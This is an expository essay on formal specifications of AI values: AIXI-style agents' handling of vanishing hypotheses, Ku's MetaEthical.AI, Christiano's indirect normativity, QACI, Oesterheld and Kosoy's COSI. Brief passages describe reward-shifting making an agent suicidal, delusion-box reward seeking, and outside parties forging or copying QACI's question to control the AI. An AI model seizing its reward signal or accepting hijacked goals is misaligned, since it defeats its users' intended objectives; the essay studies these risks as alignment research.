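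### Hypotheses that stop predicting

A designer who replaces reward with a utility function still has to choose how to treat hypotheses that stop printing percepts. This choice can reverse what the agent does, and the designer cannot avoid it by discarding those hypotheses in advance, because no program can identify all of them.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of ending before the reward arrives. Rewards are discounted over time, with the first multiplied by 1/2, the second by 1/4, the third by 1/8 and so on.

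Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Suppose that an ended interaction means that the agent is dead and gets nothing more. If it always takes the risky action, it has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, a 1/4 chance of receiving the second, and so on. The total is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + ...) = 2/3,

so the agent plays safe.

Now suppose the missing probability means only that the hypothesis has failed to make a prediction. It is then natural to normalise, which raises the probability of a reward of 2 after the risky action from 1/2 to 1, because no other percept has any probability. Always taking the risky action now has a value of 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 2, twice the value of playing safe, so the agent takes the risk every time.

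Wyeth and Hutter also consider an agent that treats the missing part as unknown and assumes the worst. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 in every later cycle. The agent is then sure of at least 1 in total, and the extra reward from the risky action adds 1/3.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
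| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Unknown, so assume the worst | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
| A missing prediction, so normalise | 1 | 2 | Risky |

The cautious-sounding rule in the middle row depends on which rewards the designer lists as possible. If the list included 0, a reward the environment never gives, the worst continuation would give no reward, the value would drop to 2/3, and the agent would play safe.

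Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that when the missing probability is treated as death, rescaling or shifting all the rewards can turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. In the perilous environment, for example, subtracting 1 from both rewards leaves a reward of 0 for the safe action and 1 for the risky one. Playing safe then has a value of 0 and taking the risk has a value of 1/3, so the agent takes the risk. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally changes nothing, but here death still counts as 0, so it is now no worse than a safe life.

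Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they do not think ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. Normalising is not a safe default either, because although it removed a false expectation that rewards would stop in the copying environment, it removes a real risk of death from the agent's calculations in the perilous one.

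## How MetaEthical.AI derives values from models of brains

AIXI needs someone else to supply its rewards or utility function. June Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI to calculate a utility function from models of the world and the adult human brains in it. Ku released the code in 2019 with an introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. (Metasemantics is the study of what gives words and thoughts their meaning.) Late that year Ku published a more readable outline in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*.

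For each brain, the program finds a description in terms of beliefs and preferences, works out what they are about, and calculates what the brain would value if it lived up to its own standards. It then turns every brain's values into preferences between events in the world and combines them. A human brain is too complicated to follow through these steps, but an invented brain with four cells can illustrate them.

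### A brain with four cells

The program represents each brain as a causal Markov model, which specifies how each state of the brain leads to the next. In the invented brain, each cell is either on or off. The cold cell and the ache cell respond to the outside world. The taste cell stores a preference. The switch cell, when it comes on, flips the switch of a heater. The brain follows two rules:

- The switch cell comes on if the cold cell and the taste cell match, and otherwise goes off.
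- If the ache cell is on, the taste cell copies the cold cell. Otherwise it stays as it is.

| Cold | Ache | Taste | Next taste | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | on | on |
| on | on | off | on | off |
| on | off | on | on | on |
| on | off | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | off | off |
| off | on | off | off | on |
| off | off | on | on | off |
| off | off | off | off | on |

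When its taste cell is on, this brain flips the switch whenever it is cold, so it seeks warmth. When the cell is off, it flips the switch whenever it is warm, so it seeks cold. Suppose it starts with the cell off, in a world where cold rooms eventually make it ache.

The example performs this first step in full, because the table gives the brain's response to every possible input. Nobody has such a table for a human brain, but Ku assumes that one is available.

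### Finding beliefs and preferences

The program next selects a decision algorithm that describes the brain by its beliefs, preferences and rules of choice instead of its physical states. Ku includes both first-order preferences, which concern what to do, and higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide.

One candidate reading of the four-cell brain is reflective. On this reading, the brain prefers its cold cell to be off when the taste cell is on, and on when the taste cell is off. It believes that flipping the switch will change the cold cell. It also has a higher-order standard against continuing to prefer a sensation that comes with an ache.

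A candidate decision algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure. Ku requires a rule for translating brain states into states of the algorithm, such that running the brain forward and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.

In the second row of the table, the brain is cold and aching and has a taste for cold. If we run the brain forward, the taste cell comes on and the switch cell stays off. This translates to the brain now preferring its cold cell off and not having acted. If we translate first, the brain has no reason to act because it has the sensation it prefers. But the sensation comes with an ache, so by its standard it should drop the preference. Both routes give the same result. The reflective reading passes in all eight rows, and anyone can check this by hand.

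The decision algorithm must also compress the brain's behaviour, meaning that a description in terms of beliefs and preferences should allow a shorter program to reproduce that behaviour. MetaEthical.AI measures this by Kolmogorov complexity. The four-cell brain is too small to illustrate this step properly. The last two columns of its table hold only 16 bits of information, and even a short description of preferences and standards would be longer than that in any ordinary programming language, so the score would depend almost entirely on the choice of language. In a human brain the savings could be very large, since one belief might summarise the states of millions of cells.

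Matching and compression still leave too many candidates. One is a contrarian reading, in which the brain has the opposite preferences and always chooses the action that serves them worst. This reading predicts the same behaviour, and its description is hardly any longer. Ku excludes it with a requirement of charity, which favours decision algorithms whose beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability and whose choices serve their preferences.

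Finally, the decision algorithm should be "ambitious", explaining as much of the brain as possible. This matters because the four-cell brain also has a mechanical reading, in which it has preferences about its cold cell but no standards for them, and an ache just resets the taste cell, as a knock on the head might. The mechanical reading is charitable too, but it leaves the changes of taste unexplained. The reflective reading is more ambitious because it explains them as decisions.

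Ku's method combines David Chalmers's account of when a physical system counts as carrying out a computation with Daniel Dennett's argument that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps explain its behaviour. Ku holds that beliefs and desires are real physical states, and that the role these states play is what makes them beliefs and desires.

### What the preferences are about

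In Ku's theory, a basic sensation refers only to its own occurrence. The cold cell means something like "this cell is on", not "the room is cold". More complicated thoughts combine these elements through logic and through cause and effect.

The four-cell brain's preferences are therefore about its own cold cell. Once it has come to prefer warmth, numbing the nerve that feeds the cell would satisfy it as much as heating the room would, just as a delusion box satisfies an agent that maximises its reward signal.

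A more sophisticated brain can have preferences about the room. Suppose we add a frost cell, which comes on when the brain sees frost on the window. A hot-water bottle turns the cold cell off, but the brain keeps the heater running while it can still see frost. It never wipes the frost away, as it would if it wanted only to turn off both cells. The better explanation is that this brain wants to change whatever causes both the chill and the frost, which is the temperature of the room. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku argues that brains gain the ability to refer to external things by reasoning about the causes of their sensations.

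A reader objected that a thermostat's goal depends on what its switch is connected to. A thermostat that runs a heater has a different goal from one that runs an air conditioner, even if the two are identical inside. The reader argued that human desires likewise get their content partly from people's surroundings.

Ku replied by distinguishing a term's reference from its intension, which is roughly a rule that gives the reference in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning because in some possible worlds they would refer to different ones. The intension depends only on what happens inside the brain, and the world then determines the reference. On this view, the four-cell brain has the same preference whatever machine its switch runs, and the wiring affects only whether the brain gets what it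 prefers.

The reader also worried that, if Ku's program attributes a desire because this gives a better explanation, it is unclear for whom the explanation is better. A being that knew the position of every particle in a brain could predict the brain's behaviour from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs or desires. The reader would want such a being to interpret people by those people's own standards of interpretation.

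Ku's code defines a brain's beliefs and preferences as those given by a compressed and charitable description of it, so the program searches for such a description whether or not beliefs and desires are useful for prediction. This definition determines what the program will do, but not whether people would accept Ku's criteria as the right way to interpret them.

### Living up to one's own standards

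So far the program has found what a brain prefers now. Ku wants the AI to pursue the brain's "rational utility function," the term in Ku's outline for what the brain would prefer if its decisions better met its own higher-order standards.

Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly, but came to think brains are too messy for this. The later version simulates every possible continuation of the brain and combines their final preferences. It gives a continuation more weight if it is likely, if its decisions about what to value satisfy the brain's standards well, and if it has a high degree of "agential identity" with the original brain.

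Agential identity means that the brain's values have not changed for unrelated reasons. A simulation has to put the brain in some situation, which may alter its values through noise, bias or mere association. Ku calls these changes distortions. Without a penalty for them, the program might end up with the values of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion" instead of the original person's.

The four-cell brain starts with a taste for cold. In one possible future, it sits in a cold room, aches, and acquires a taste for warmth. In a second, the heater is stuck on, so the brain never aches and keeps its taste for cold. In a third, it acquires a taste for warmth, but then a blow to the head turns the taste cell off again. The brain's rules determine the final tastes, but the scores in the table and the simple method of multiplying them are invented.

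| Future | Likelihood | Meets its standards | Agential identity | Weight | Final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aches in the cold | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Warmth |
| Heater stuck on | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | Cold |
| Blow to the head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.004 | Cold |

On likelihood alone, cold would score higher, 0.7 to 0.3. With the other two scores included, warmth scores higher, 0.3 to 0.104. The program would therefore assign this brain a rational preference for warmth, even though the brain currently seeks cold.

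The result depends heavily on the earlier choice of a decision algorithm. Under the mechanical reading, the brain has no higher-order standards, so every future meets them equally well, and the ache is a distortion, as the blow is. If the second score is 1 throughout and the first future's agential identity falls to 0.1, that future's weight falls to 0.03. The second future's weight rises to 0.5 and the third's to 0.02, so cold wins by 0.52 to 0.03. The two readings give opposite answers even though they predict the same behaviour in every situation, and the preference for ambitious explanations is the only basis for choosing between them.

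A reader of the outline raised a similar, more general problem, asking how the program could tell distortions from rational values when one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku answered that noise and bias are only examples of what the definition will probably catch. The definition counts any change in values as a distortion unless it comes from satisfying higher-order standards. This is precise once the program has identified the standards, but identifying them can be hard, as the four-cell brain shows.

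The reader also thought it strange to preserve a person's identity by removing distortions, since many of the differences between people are departures from a shared ideal. Ku does not believe in norms that apply to all agents. Humans probably have similar standards because they evolved together, but upbringing and surroundings would leave some differences. Even two people with the same standard could reach different values, because the standard might take account of each person's current state.

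Ku's program does not specify what people's standards are, but Ku suspects that they amount to some version of reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person has adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

Another reader asked about people whose moral views come largely from competition for status, and who want to freeze those views against further reflection. Ku replied that competition for status is one of the biases the program avoids, and that conscious desires matter little unless the person's standards endorse them. That answer works if the wish to freeze one's views is an ordinary desire. If it is itself one of the person's higher-order standards, the program can overrule it only on the basis of another of that person's standards, so it could not do so for someone whose standards all oppose reflection.

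Ku considers such biases a bigger problem for Paul Christiano's rival definition, which simulates whole people and so includes all their flaws. Ku would rather extrapolate from the reasoning people use to judge their own values. But MetaEthical.AI also has to simulate whole brains, so its advantage depends on how well agential identity filters out the flaws.

### Combining the values of many brains

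Each brain's values are still expressed in its own terms. One brain might want to change "whatever causes this chill" and another to preserve "whatever keeps that window frosty". The program looks up what each expression refers to in the world model. If both refer to the temperature of the room, the program can detect that the brains disagree about the same thing. This step is trivial for the original four-cell brain, because its preference is about one of its own cells, which already appears in the world model.

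The program then combines the results using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one. Ku describes it as choosing a centre of gravity among the brains' utility functions. The program also uses the same kind of rule to combine the possible continuations of a single brain.

The four-cell brain can only have a preference between the two states of its cold cell, so this step needs brains with more senses. Suppose three such brains share a room and can have heating, fresh air or music.

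| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain 1 | Heating | Fresh air | Music |
| Brain 2 | Fresh air | Music | Heating |
| Brain 3 | Music | Heating | Fresh air |

A simple way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs of options they put in opposite orders. The best compromise is then the ranking with the smallest total distance from the three brains' rankings. Here each brain's own ranking has a total of 4 and every other ranking has a larger total, so the three brains' rankings tie.

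In 2019 a reader pointed out that the program's output was only a ranking. Suppose the tie is broken in favour of Brain 1, so the AI ranks heating above fresh air and fresh air above music. This ranking doesn't determine whether the AI should choose fresh air for certain or toss a coin between heating and music. If heating is worth 10, fresh air 9 and music 0, fresh air is better, because the coin toss is worth only 5 on average. If fresh air is worth 1 instead, the coin toss is better, even though the ranking is the same.

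This gap was serious because an AI rarely knows exactly what its actions will lead to, so nearly all its choices are gambles. Ku called the point a "nice catch" and agreed that the brains' utility functions would probably have to rank gambles as well as outcomes. Such a ranking would contain the missing information. For example, a brain that prefers fresh air to the coin toss must value it at more than halfway between music and heating. But even three outcomes give infinitely many gambles, so a program could no longer measure the distance between two rankings by counting pairs.

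The reader also noticed that the compromise depends on how the world model divides up outcomes. Suppose the heater can stand on the left or the right side of the room, and none of the brains cares which. If the world model lists these as two outcomes, every disagreement about heating counts twice. Brain 3's ranking now has a total distance of 6 and the other two brains' rankings have 7 each, so music wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Ku replied that the initial version takes the list of outcomes as given, perhaps from an oracle or from a world model the AI has inferred.

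### The state of the code

Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory, and added philosophical comments throughout the code. Ku apologises in the introduction for not writing it in English.

Ku reports that, at first, components that had seemed easy to define often turned out to need more philosophy. Over time the gaps became merely technical, and eventually Ku could find none. Ku then wrote automated tests, which uncovered more bugs, most of them minor. About 42% of the procedures had a test, but these were generally the easier ones, and the tests used simple cases. Code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. Ku expected many more bugs in the untested parts, though probably small ones, and wanted other people to check the work.

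The tests can show that a procedure does what Ku intended on a small input, but not that Ku intended the right thing. The missing ranking of gambles was a mistake in what Ku intended, and a reader found it by thinking about what an AI would need.

Ku invited readers to point to any function in the code that nobody knows how to compute. The only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, which Ku suggested replacing with a finite approximation. The rest should be computable, although it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. To be computable, every search in the program must be finite. A program can work through all of a brain's possible inputs and continuations only if the models have finitely many states and the continuations end.

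If Ku is right, the whole definition is limit-computable, because a real program could run every step with its current estimates of Kolmogorov complexity and start again whenever an estimate fell. Stopping early could change the result. Suppose the best program found so far for the mechanical reading takes 280 bits and the best for the reflective reading takes 300. The mechanical reading has the shorter program, so the AI concludes that the brain prefers cold. If a later round finds a 120-bit program for the reflective reading, the AI will conclude that the brain prefers warmth.

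Ku has not published a revised version of the theory since 2021. The abstract of the 2021 talk is the same as the 2019 one, although one reader thought Ku had made small changes in between. As of July 2026, Ku's forum page listed no later post about the project. Ku may have changed the code without announcing it, including to make it rank gambles.

Ku later did related work. In a post for a research training programme's winter 2022 cohort, Hänni describes a project with Ku and others to find concepts inside AI models. The approach resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method that gives a theory's unfamiliar terms whatever meanings make the theory as true as possible. Hänni learned about Ramsification from a talk by Ku.

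MetaEthical.AI looks for brain states that behave as beliefs and preferences should, and the later project similarly looks for patterns in an AI model's internal activity. For example, a pattern that represents truth should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. A pattern that represents utility should assign a gamble the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. But the expected value of any quantity, such as an amount of money, also fits that description, so the search could find something other than what the model prefers. The team had not yet run most of the experiments that Hänni proposed on existing models.

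## Other formal definitions of values and what they take as given

MetaEthical.AI needs a complete model of every adult human brain and a theory of what it is for a brain to value something. Other researchers have written formal goals for an AI that avoid one or both of these requirements, but each definition takes something else as given.

### A simulated person with unlimited time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, leaves the philosophy to a simulated person. The definition has four steps:

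1. Scan a volunteer's brain and search by brute force for a mathematical model that explains the data. This model is the simulated person.
2. Define an ideal computer with unlimited speed and memory.
3. Let the person use this computer for as long as they like and then output a number.
4. Have the AI act to make that number as high as possible.

The AI can affect the number because the person can simulate the AI. For instance, the person might simulate a world like ours, watch what the AI does there, and output 1 if the AI cures diseases and 0 if it hurts people. The real AI runs the same program as the simulated one, so it gets a 1 only if that program cures diseases. In the discussion of the forum post *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, Christiano added that the person could use the number to encourage the AI to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

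Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. The forum post warns against running an AI with these values, but argues that a precise definition at least lets people state their objections concretely.

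One reader soon pointed out that a person shut in a box for life with a moral question might go mad, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer could start by building a pleasant place to work and simulating some colleagues. Another reader thought this was far too hard for one person, who would have to organise a whole society while keeping everyone's values from drifting. Others worried that the person would put off the work forever to spend time with simulated companions, or would turn out to be selfish and have the AI serve the simulation instead of living people.

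The person might also start a program that never stops, in which case there is no number. A fixed time limit for each program, say a million years, would prevent this, but Christiano wanted the person to be able to run arbitrarily long programs eventually. One reader suggested giving the imaginary computer a halting oracle.

If the number exists, it is computable, because any single answer is. But no general method can determine whether such a simulation will ever produce a number. The brute-force search for a brain model has the same problem unless it limits how long each candidate can run.

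### Whole people or only their reasoning

The reader who asked Ku about competition for status also asked what advantages MetaEthical.AI had over Christiano's definition. They liked that Christiano's was more agnostic about metaethics and were not convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. If Ku has the wrong theory of what values are, MetaEthical.AI will calculate the wrong thing, whereas Christiano's simulated person can spend a thousand years on metaethics and change their mind.

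Ku answered that simulated people would keep their biases. They might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, go subtly insane in their strange surroundings, or gradually become different people with different values. Extra safeguards could reduce these risks, but Ku compared such safeguards to epicycles, the circles that astronomers once added to make a mistaken theory of the planets fit. Even the most virtuous people in history had glaring moral flaws, so Ku did not want to rely on picking the right person.

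Ku accepted that a built-in metaethical theory could be brittle. One remedy would be to check whether the theory matches our concept of "ought". Ideally the theory would also correct itself, so that an adequate starting point would eventually lead to the right theory. Ku would still want the AI to show its work, and would judge it partly by its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems.

These remedies bring Ku closer to Christiano. A theory that corrects itself needs some way to judge proposed corrections, and Christiano uses the simulated person for this. Christiano's definition is not neutral either, since it assumes that an AI should do what one person would conclude after long reflection. The remaining disagreement is about whether a person's reflection over thousands of years is more likely to go wrong than a philosopher's account of good reflection. Nobody has a way to test such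 long reflection, and the four-cell brain showed how much can depend on the philosopher's account.

### A question stored in the physical world

Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson (2023), of the alignment research group Orthogonal, also rely on a person's answer, but without a brain scan. They call their definition QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Before the AI starts, a computer stores a long random file, called the question, whose contents do not matter. A user opens it, thinks for perhaps a day, and stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had instead contained a request such as "return a good scoring of actions".

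This requires a mathematical definition of where the file is. Leake and Persson consider every universe that an ideal quantum computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. Within a universe, they locate the file with a pair of programs. One splits the state of the world into the file and everything else, and the other joins them back together. Simpler and faster programs get more weight.

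Suppose the state of the whole world is 01101001 and the question is 10. A splitting program can read the question from the fifth and sixth bits and set the other six aside. To ask 01 instead, the joining program puts 01 in the gap, which gives 01100101. But the third and fourth bits are also 10, so another splitting program could read the question from those. A third could read the last two bits, 01, and flip both to get 10. The bits these other programs read may have nothing to do with the user's computer.

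A longer question makes such mistakes much less likely. A random file of a million bits will almost certainly not appear elsewhere by chance. A program could make unrelated bits match the file by flipping some of them, but it would need a list of which bits to flip. That list would take about a million bits, so the program would get almost no weight.

A long file can still be copied deliberately. Someone in the distant future might store the same file to supply their own answers and so control the AI. Leake and Persson therefore use two large files of observations to help locate the AI, one made before the question and one made after it but before the AI starts. The files would probably include the AI's own code, a full explanation of QACI and much of the internet. The definition requires the question to come before the second file and favors matches that are close in time.

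After the replacement, physics runs forward from the altered state. The definition gives more weight to altered worlds that share most of their past with the real one, then uses another pair of programs to find the answer. Each answer carries a signature that people must have enough computing power to produce, but the AI and the locating programs must not. Otherwise a program could make up a signed answer instead of finding one. Leake and Persson suggest a signature that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to an ordinary one, but they have not fully formalised this requirement.

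The user's answer must be a mathematical formula that scores every available action, so the AI does not have to interpret English. The formula can itself use QACI to ask the user further questions, so a user who runs out of time could pass their notes to another counterfactual version of themselves. A chain of such versions could do thousands of years of work.

The last step combines the scores from every possible location of the question. Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the answers at each location to add up to 1, so that a location doesn't count for less because its answer is harder to find. Suppose there are two locations, with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the programs find an answer with weight 0.5 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Multiplying these weights without rescaling would give 0.3 and 0.02, and the second location would hardly count. Rescaling keeps the weights at 0.6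 and 0.4. If the first user's formula gives an action a score of 0.9 and the second's gives it 0.2, its final score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Leake and Persson are also considering replacing this average with a bargaining rule, to make it harder for hostile scoring functions to threaten the others.

The AI takes only one action, but that action can be to run itself again with new inputs. In an earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake listed ways the idea could fail. Programs that return garbage in the altered worlds might outweigh the ones that work, hostile intelligences might supply most of the answers, or arbitrary choices in how programs are encoded might dominate the scores. The 2023 version has defences against the first two, but no proof that they are strong enough.

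Leake called the earlier version "highly uncomputable", and the later one is too. For example, it considers only programs that always stop, and no program can identify all of these.

### Preferences in every physical object

QACI singles out one user, whereas Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, counts the preferences of everything. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, so formalizing it requires defining "everyone". Economists usually start with a list of people and their utility functions, but a physical description of the world contains no such list.

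Oesterheld uses cellular automata as simple model worlds. A cellular automaton consists of cells, each in one of a few states, and a fixed rule that determines the world's next state from its current one. Any finite set of cells in particular states counts as a structure, whether or not it resembles an object such as a brain or a rock.

To find out what a structure s wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone with a utility function u chose to put it there, and uses Bayes' theorem to infer u from the choice:

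P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is how plausible the goal is before looking at the structure, and could be higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the chance that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this structure. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 100 structures could occupy a patch of cells. Eighty of them increase disorder, and four of those eighty also keep a distant cell lit. The chooser picks at random among the structures that serve the goal. For one of the four, with invented priors, the calculation is as follows:

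| Possible goal | P(u) | P(s given u) | Product | P(u given s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cell lit | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 73% |
| Increase disorder | 0.1 | 1/80 | 0.00125 | 4% |
| Indifferent to everything | 0.8 | 1/100 | 0.008 | 23% |

The structure serves the first two goals equally well, but keeping the cell lit is the better explanation because few structures do it. The structure's welfare is the average of the utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. If each goal is worth 1 when achieved and indifference is always worth 0, the structure's welfare is 0.73 in a history where the cell stays lit and disorder does not increase.

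The value of a history is the total welfare of all structures at all times. Oesterheld relies on meaningless structures getting a high probability only for indifference, so that they don't affect the total, but this may not be enough. For each of the 76 structures that increase disorder without lighting the cell, the same calculation gives a 14% probability that it prefers disorder and an 86% probability that it is indifferent. In a world with one of each of the eighty structures, increasing disorder adds about 10.4 to total welfare and keeping the cell lit adds only 2.9, because the small probabilities add up across the 76 structures. If we cut the prior for disorder to 0.01 and give the difference to indifference, the totals become about 1.1 and 2.9, so keeping the cell lit adds more.

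Oesterheld acknowledges that these priors are ultimately subjective, and that P(s | u) depends on a theory of rational choice about which philosophers disagree. The scale of each utility function is another open choice. Doubling a utility function doubles the structure's influence on the total without changing what the structure prefers. Overlapping structures also count separately, so a creature and the same creature without one of its cells each add to the total.

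If P(u) is the universal prior, the probabilities are uncomputable. The total over an infinite history may also grow without limit or depend on the order of addition, although Oesterheld thinks we could still use it to compare many histories.

### Finding the user among the agents

Vanessa Kosoy also proposes looking for agents in a physical world, but aims to serve only the right ones. The approach builds on the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, in which hypotheses describe both physical states and the results of computations. An operation called the bridge transform determines roughly which computations a universe runs. Since an agent is a kind of computation, this gives a list of candidates.

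Kosoy's first version was PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. PreDCA discards any hypothesis that includes a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, because such a hypothesis probably describes a simulation run by someone trying to manipulate the AI. The AI then follows the combined utility functions of the human precursors.

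Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes a successor called Physicalist Superimitation, which Kosoy has since renamed Computational Superimitation, or COSI. For each hypothesis about the world, it does the following:

1. Identify all the agents.
2. Pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if it has no user or several.
3. Infer the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to judge what happens under that hypothesis.

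Kosoy suggests identifying the user by starting the AI in a room with one person, who reads its screen while its camera films them. No other agent would affect the AI, and be affected by it, so directly. The room must contain no other agent, or the AI could end up serving a mixture of the user and that agent. The AI serves the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change them.

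Step 3 needs a measure of how strongly a policy π pursues a goal. When the agent's prior beliefs are known, Kosoy proposes

g(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ],

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and the minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π by the utility function U. A high score means that matching the agent's success takes a long program, while describing its goal takes a short one. The utility function with the highest score is the best candidate for what the agent wants.

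Suppose no program shorter than 5,000 bits can play chess as well as a certain player, and that winning at chess takes 300 bits to define. The player's score is then at least 4,700. A rock scores almost zero, because a very short program can also do nothing. We could instead interpret the player as wanting to make exactly the moves it makes, but describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the player, so the score under that interpretation is about zero.

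The supposition about chess is false, however, because a short brute-force program can play perfectly, so even the best player would score very little. A reader made a similar point about short programs that search for an extremely long time. Kosoy agreed, and expects this version to be only a toy model. A realistic one would have to count computing time as well as program length.

Another problem is that different utility functions can lead to the same behaviour. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal in AIXI's sense for two utility functions, then the two are essentially the same apart from scale. A reader's question led Kosoy to see that this was false. If the ideal agent for a utility function never takes some action, then changing the utility of everything that follows that action to zero doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because it still avoids the action. But an AI that serves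 the agent might have new ways to reach those outcomes, and it would need to know their true value. Kosoy thinks that other versions of the conjecture might be true.

Some critics object that people do not have utility functions. Kosoy compares this to the Sun having no exact centre of mass, since it is unclear which particles belong to it, although astronomers can still use the idea. Kosoy also argues that asking which AI we should build already assumes that we have more or less definite values. These arguments support using utility functions as an approximation, but the error could matter more for an AI that optimises very hard than for an astronomer.

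COSI is still an informal outline. In a later review of the article, Marcus Ogren, who is married to Kosoy, described the proposal mainly as a proof of concept and said the underlying theory was not close to finished. Kosoy has since said that the research group CORAL hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a later version. The conditions for building it include a much more developed theory, tests on scaled-down models, and a situation in which other projects are about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refuse to pause.

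### The five definitions compared

| | What it defines | What it takes as given | Where it is uncomputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI (Ku) | A utility function that combines what all adult humans would value by their own standards | A causal model of the world and its brains, criteria for interpreting a brain, a list of outcomes, and a rule for combining values | The Kolmogorov complexity used to choose a decision algorithm |
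| Christiano | A number for the AI to raise | Scans of one person's brain, a simulated environment, and the person's judgement | Whether the person ever outputs a number, and the search for a brain model if candidates have no time limit |
| QACI (Leake and Persson) | A score for each available action | A user, a question, two files of observations, a class of possible universes, and an unforgeable signature | The simplicity weights, and which programs always stop |
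| Oesterheld | A value for each history of a cellular automaton | The automaton, a prior over utility functions and their scales, and a theory of rational choice | The universal prior, if used, and infinite sums that may not converge |
| COSI (Kosoy) | The policy that best serves the user's inferred utility function | A prior over hypotheses, a theory of which computations a universe runs, and a way to recognise the user | The Kolmogorov complexity and universal prior in the measure of agency |

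## What a working definition proves about coherence

Ku's program aims to specify what people would value by their own standards. It runs, and parts of it pass tests, but whether that shows the idea is coherent depends on which of four things "coherent" means. A definition is well formed if every term in it has a meaning and the terms fit together. It is consistent if something satisfies it, unique if only one thing does, and faithful if that thing is what its authors meant.

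The textbook definition of a square root, "the y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x", has all four properties when somebody wants the square root of 9. Small changes remove them one at a time.

| Property | A change that removes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Well formed | Replace "y² = x" with "y is nicer than x" | Nobody can check any y |
| Consistent | Let x be −9 | No real number qualifies |
| Unique | Drop "y ≥ 0" | Both 3 and −3 qualify |
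| Faithful | Look for the side of a square field, but enter its perimeter instead of its area | For a perimeter of 36 metres the answer is 6, but the sides are 9 metres long |

Compiling a program checks its grammar and, in some languages, whether each procedure receives the right kind of input. This is evidence only that the definition is well formed. A successful run can show that something satisfies the definition for one input, but it may not reveal that other things satisfy it too. For example, a program that tries whole numbers from −10 upward and stops at the first one whose square is 9 will print −3 and never reach 3.

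A proof can cover every input. For example, mathematicians have proved that every non-negative real number has exactly one non-negative square root. But no proof about square roots can show that a farmer should have entered the area. Someone could write what the farmer wants as a second formula and prove that it agrees with the first, but they would still have to ask whether the second formula matches what the farmer wants.

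Ku reports tests of the code but no proofs about it.

### From code to coherence

An argument from the code to the coherence of its target needs four premises:

1. Every procedure in the code is defined.
2. The inputs, which describe the world and the brains in it, exist as matters of fact.
3. The code returns a value for those inputs.
4. That value is what we were asking about.

A reader of Ku's 2019 introduction doubted that every procedure was defined. The reader expected to find functions that were supposed to do things nobody knows how to do, such as mapping each brain to its rational self's values, and asked how many scientific breakthroughs this would take. Ku replied by asking the reader to name a function in the code that we don't know how to compute.

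The reader pointed to two comments in the main procedure, one about matching brain models with the decision algorithms they implement and the other about the mapping to rational values. They asked whether Ku was assuming whole-brain emulations and defining both steps by how the emulations respond to inputs. Ku said this was more or less right. The procedure `implemented_by` finds each brain's decision algorithm from the brain's responses to all possible inputs.

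Ku had the stronger answer to the question as asked, because both comments describe steps that the code then spells out. But a program could have a procedure called `wisest_person` that returns the tallest person on a list. We would know how to compute that function without knowing how to find the wisest person. The reader's question about breakthroughs makes most sense as a similar doubt about whether following Ku's instructions would find what a brain believes and values.

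The challenge also misses some mistakes. For example, the function that failed to rank gambles was computable, but it computed the wrong kind of thing. If nobody meets Ku's challenge, that supports only the premise that every procedure is defined, and only modestly, because Ku was still asking for more people to check the code.

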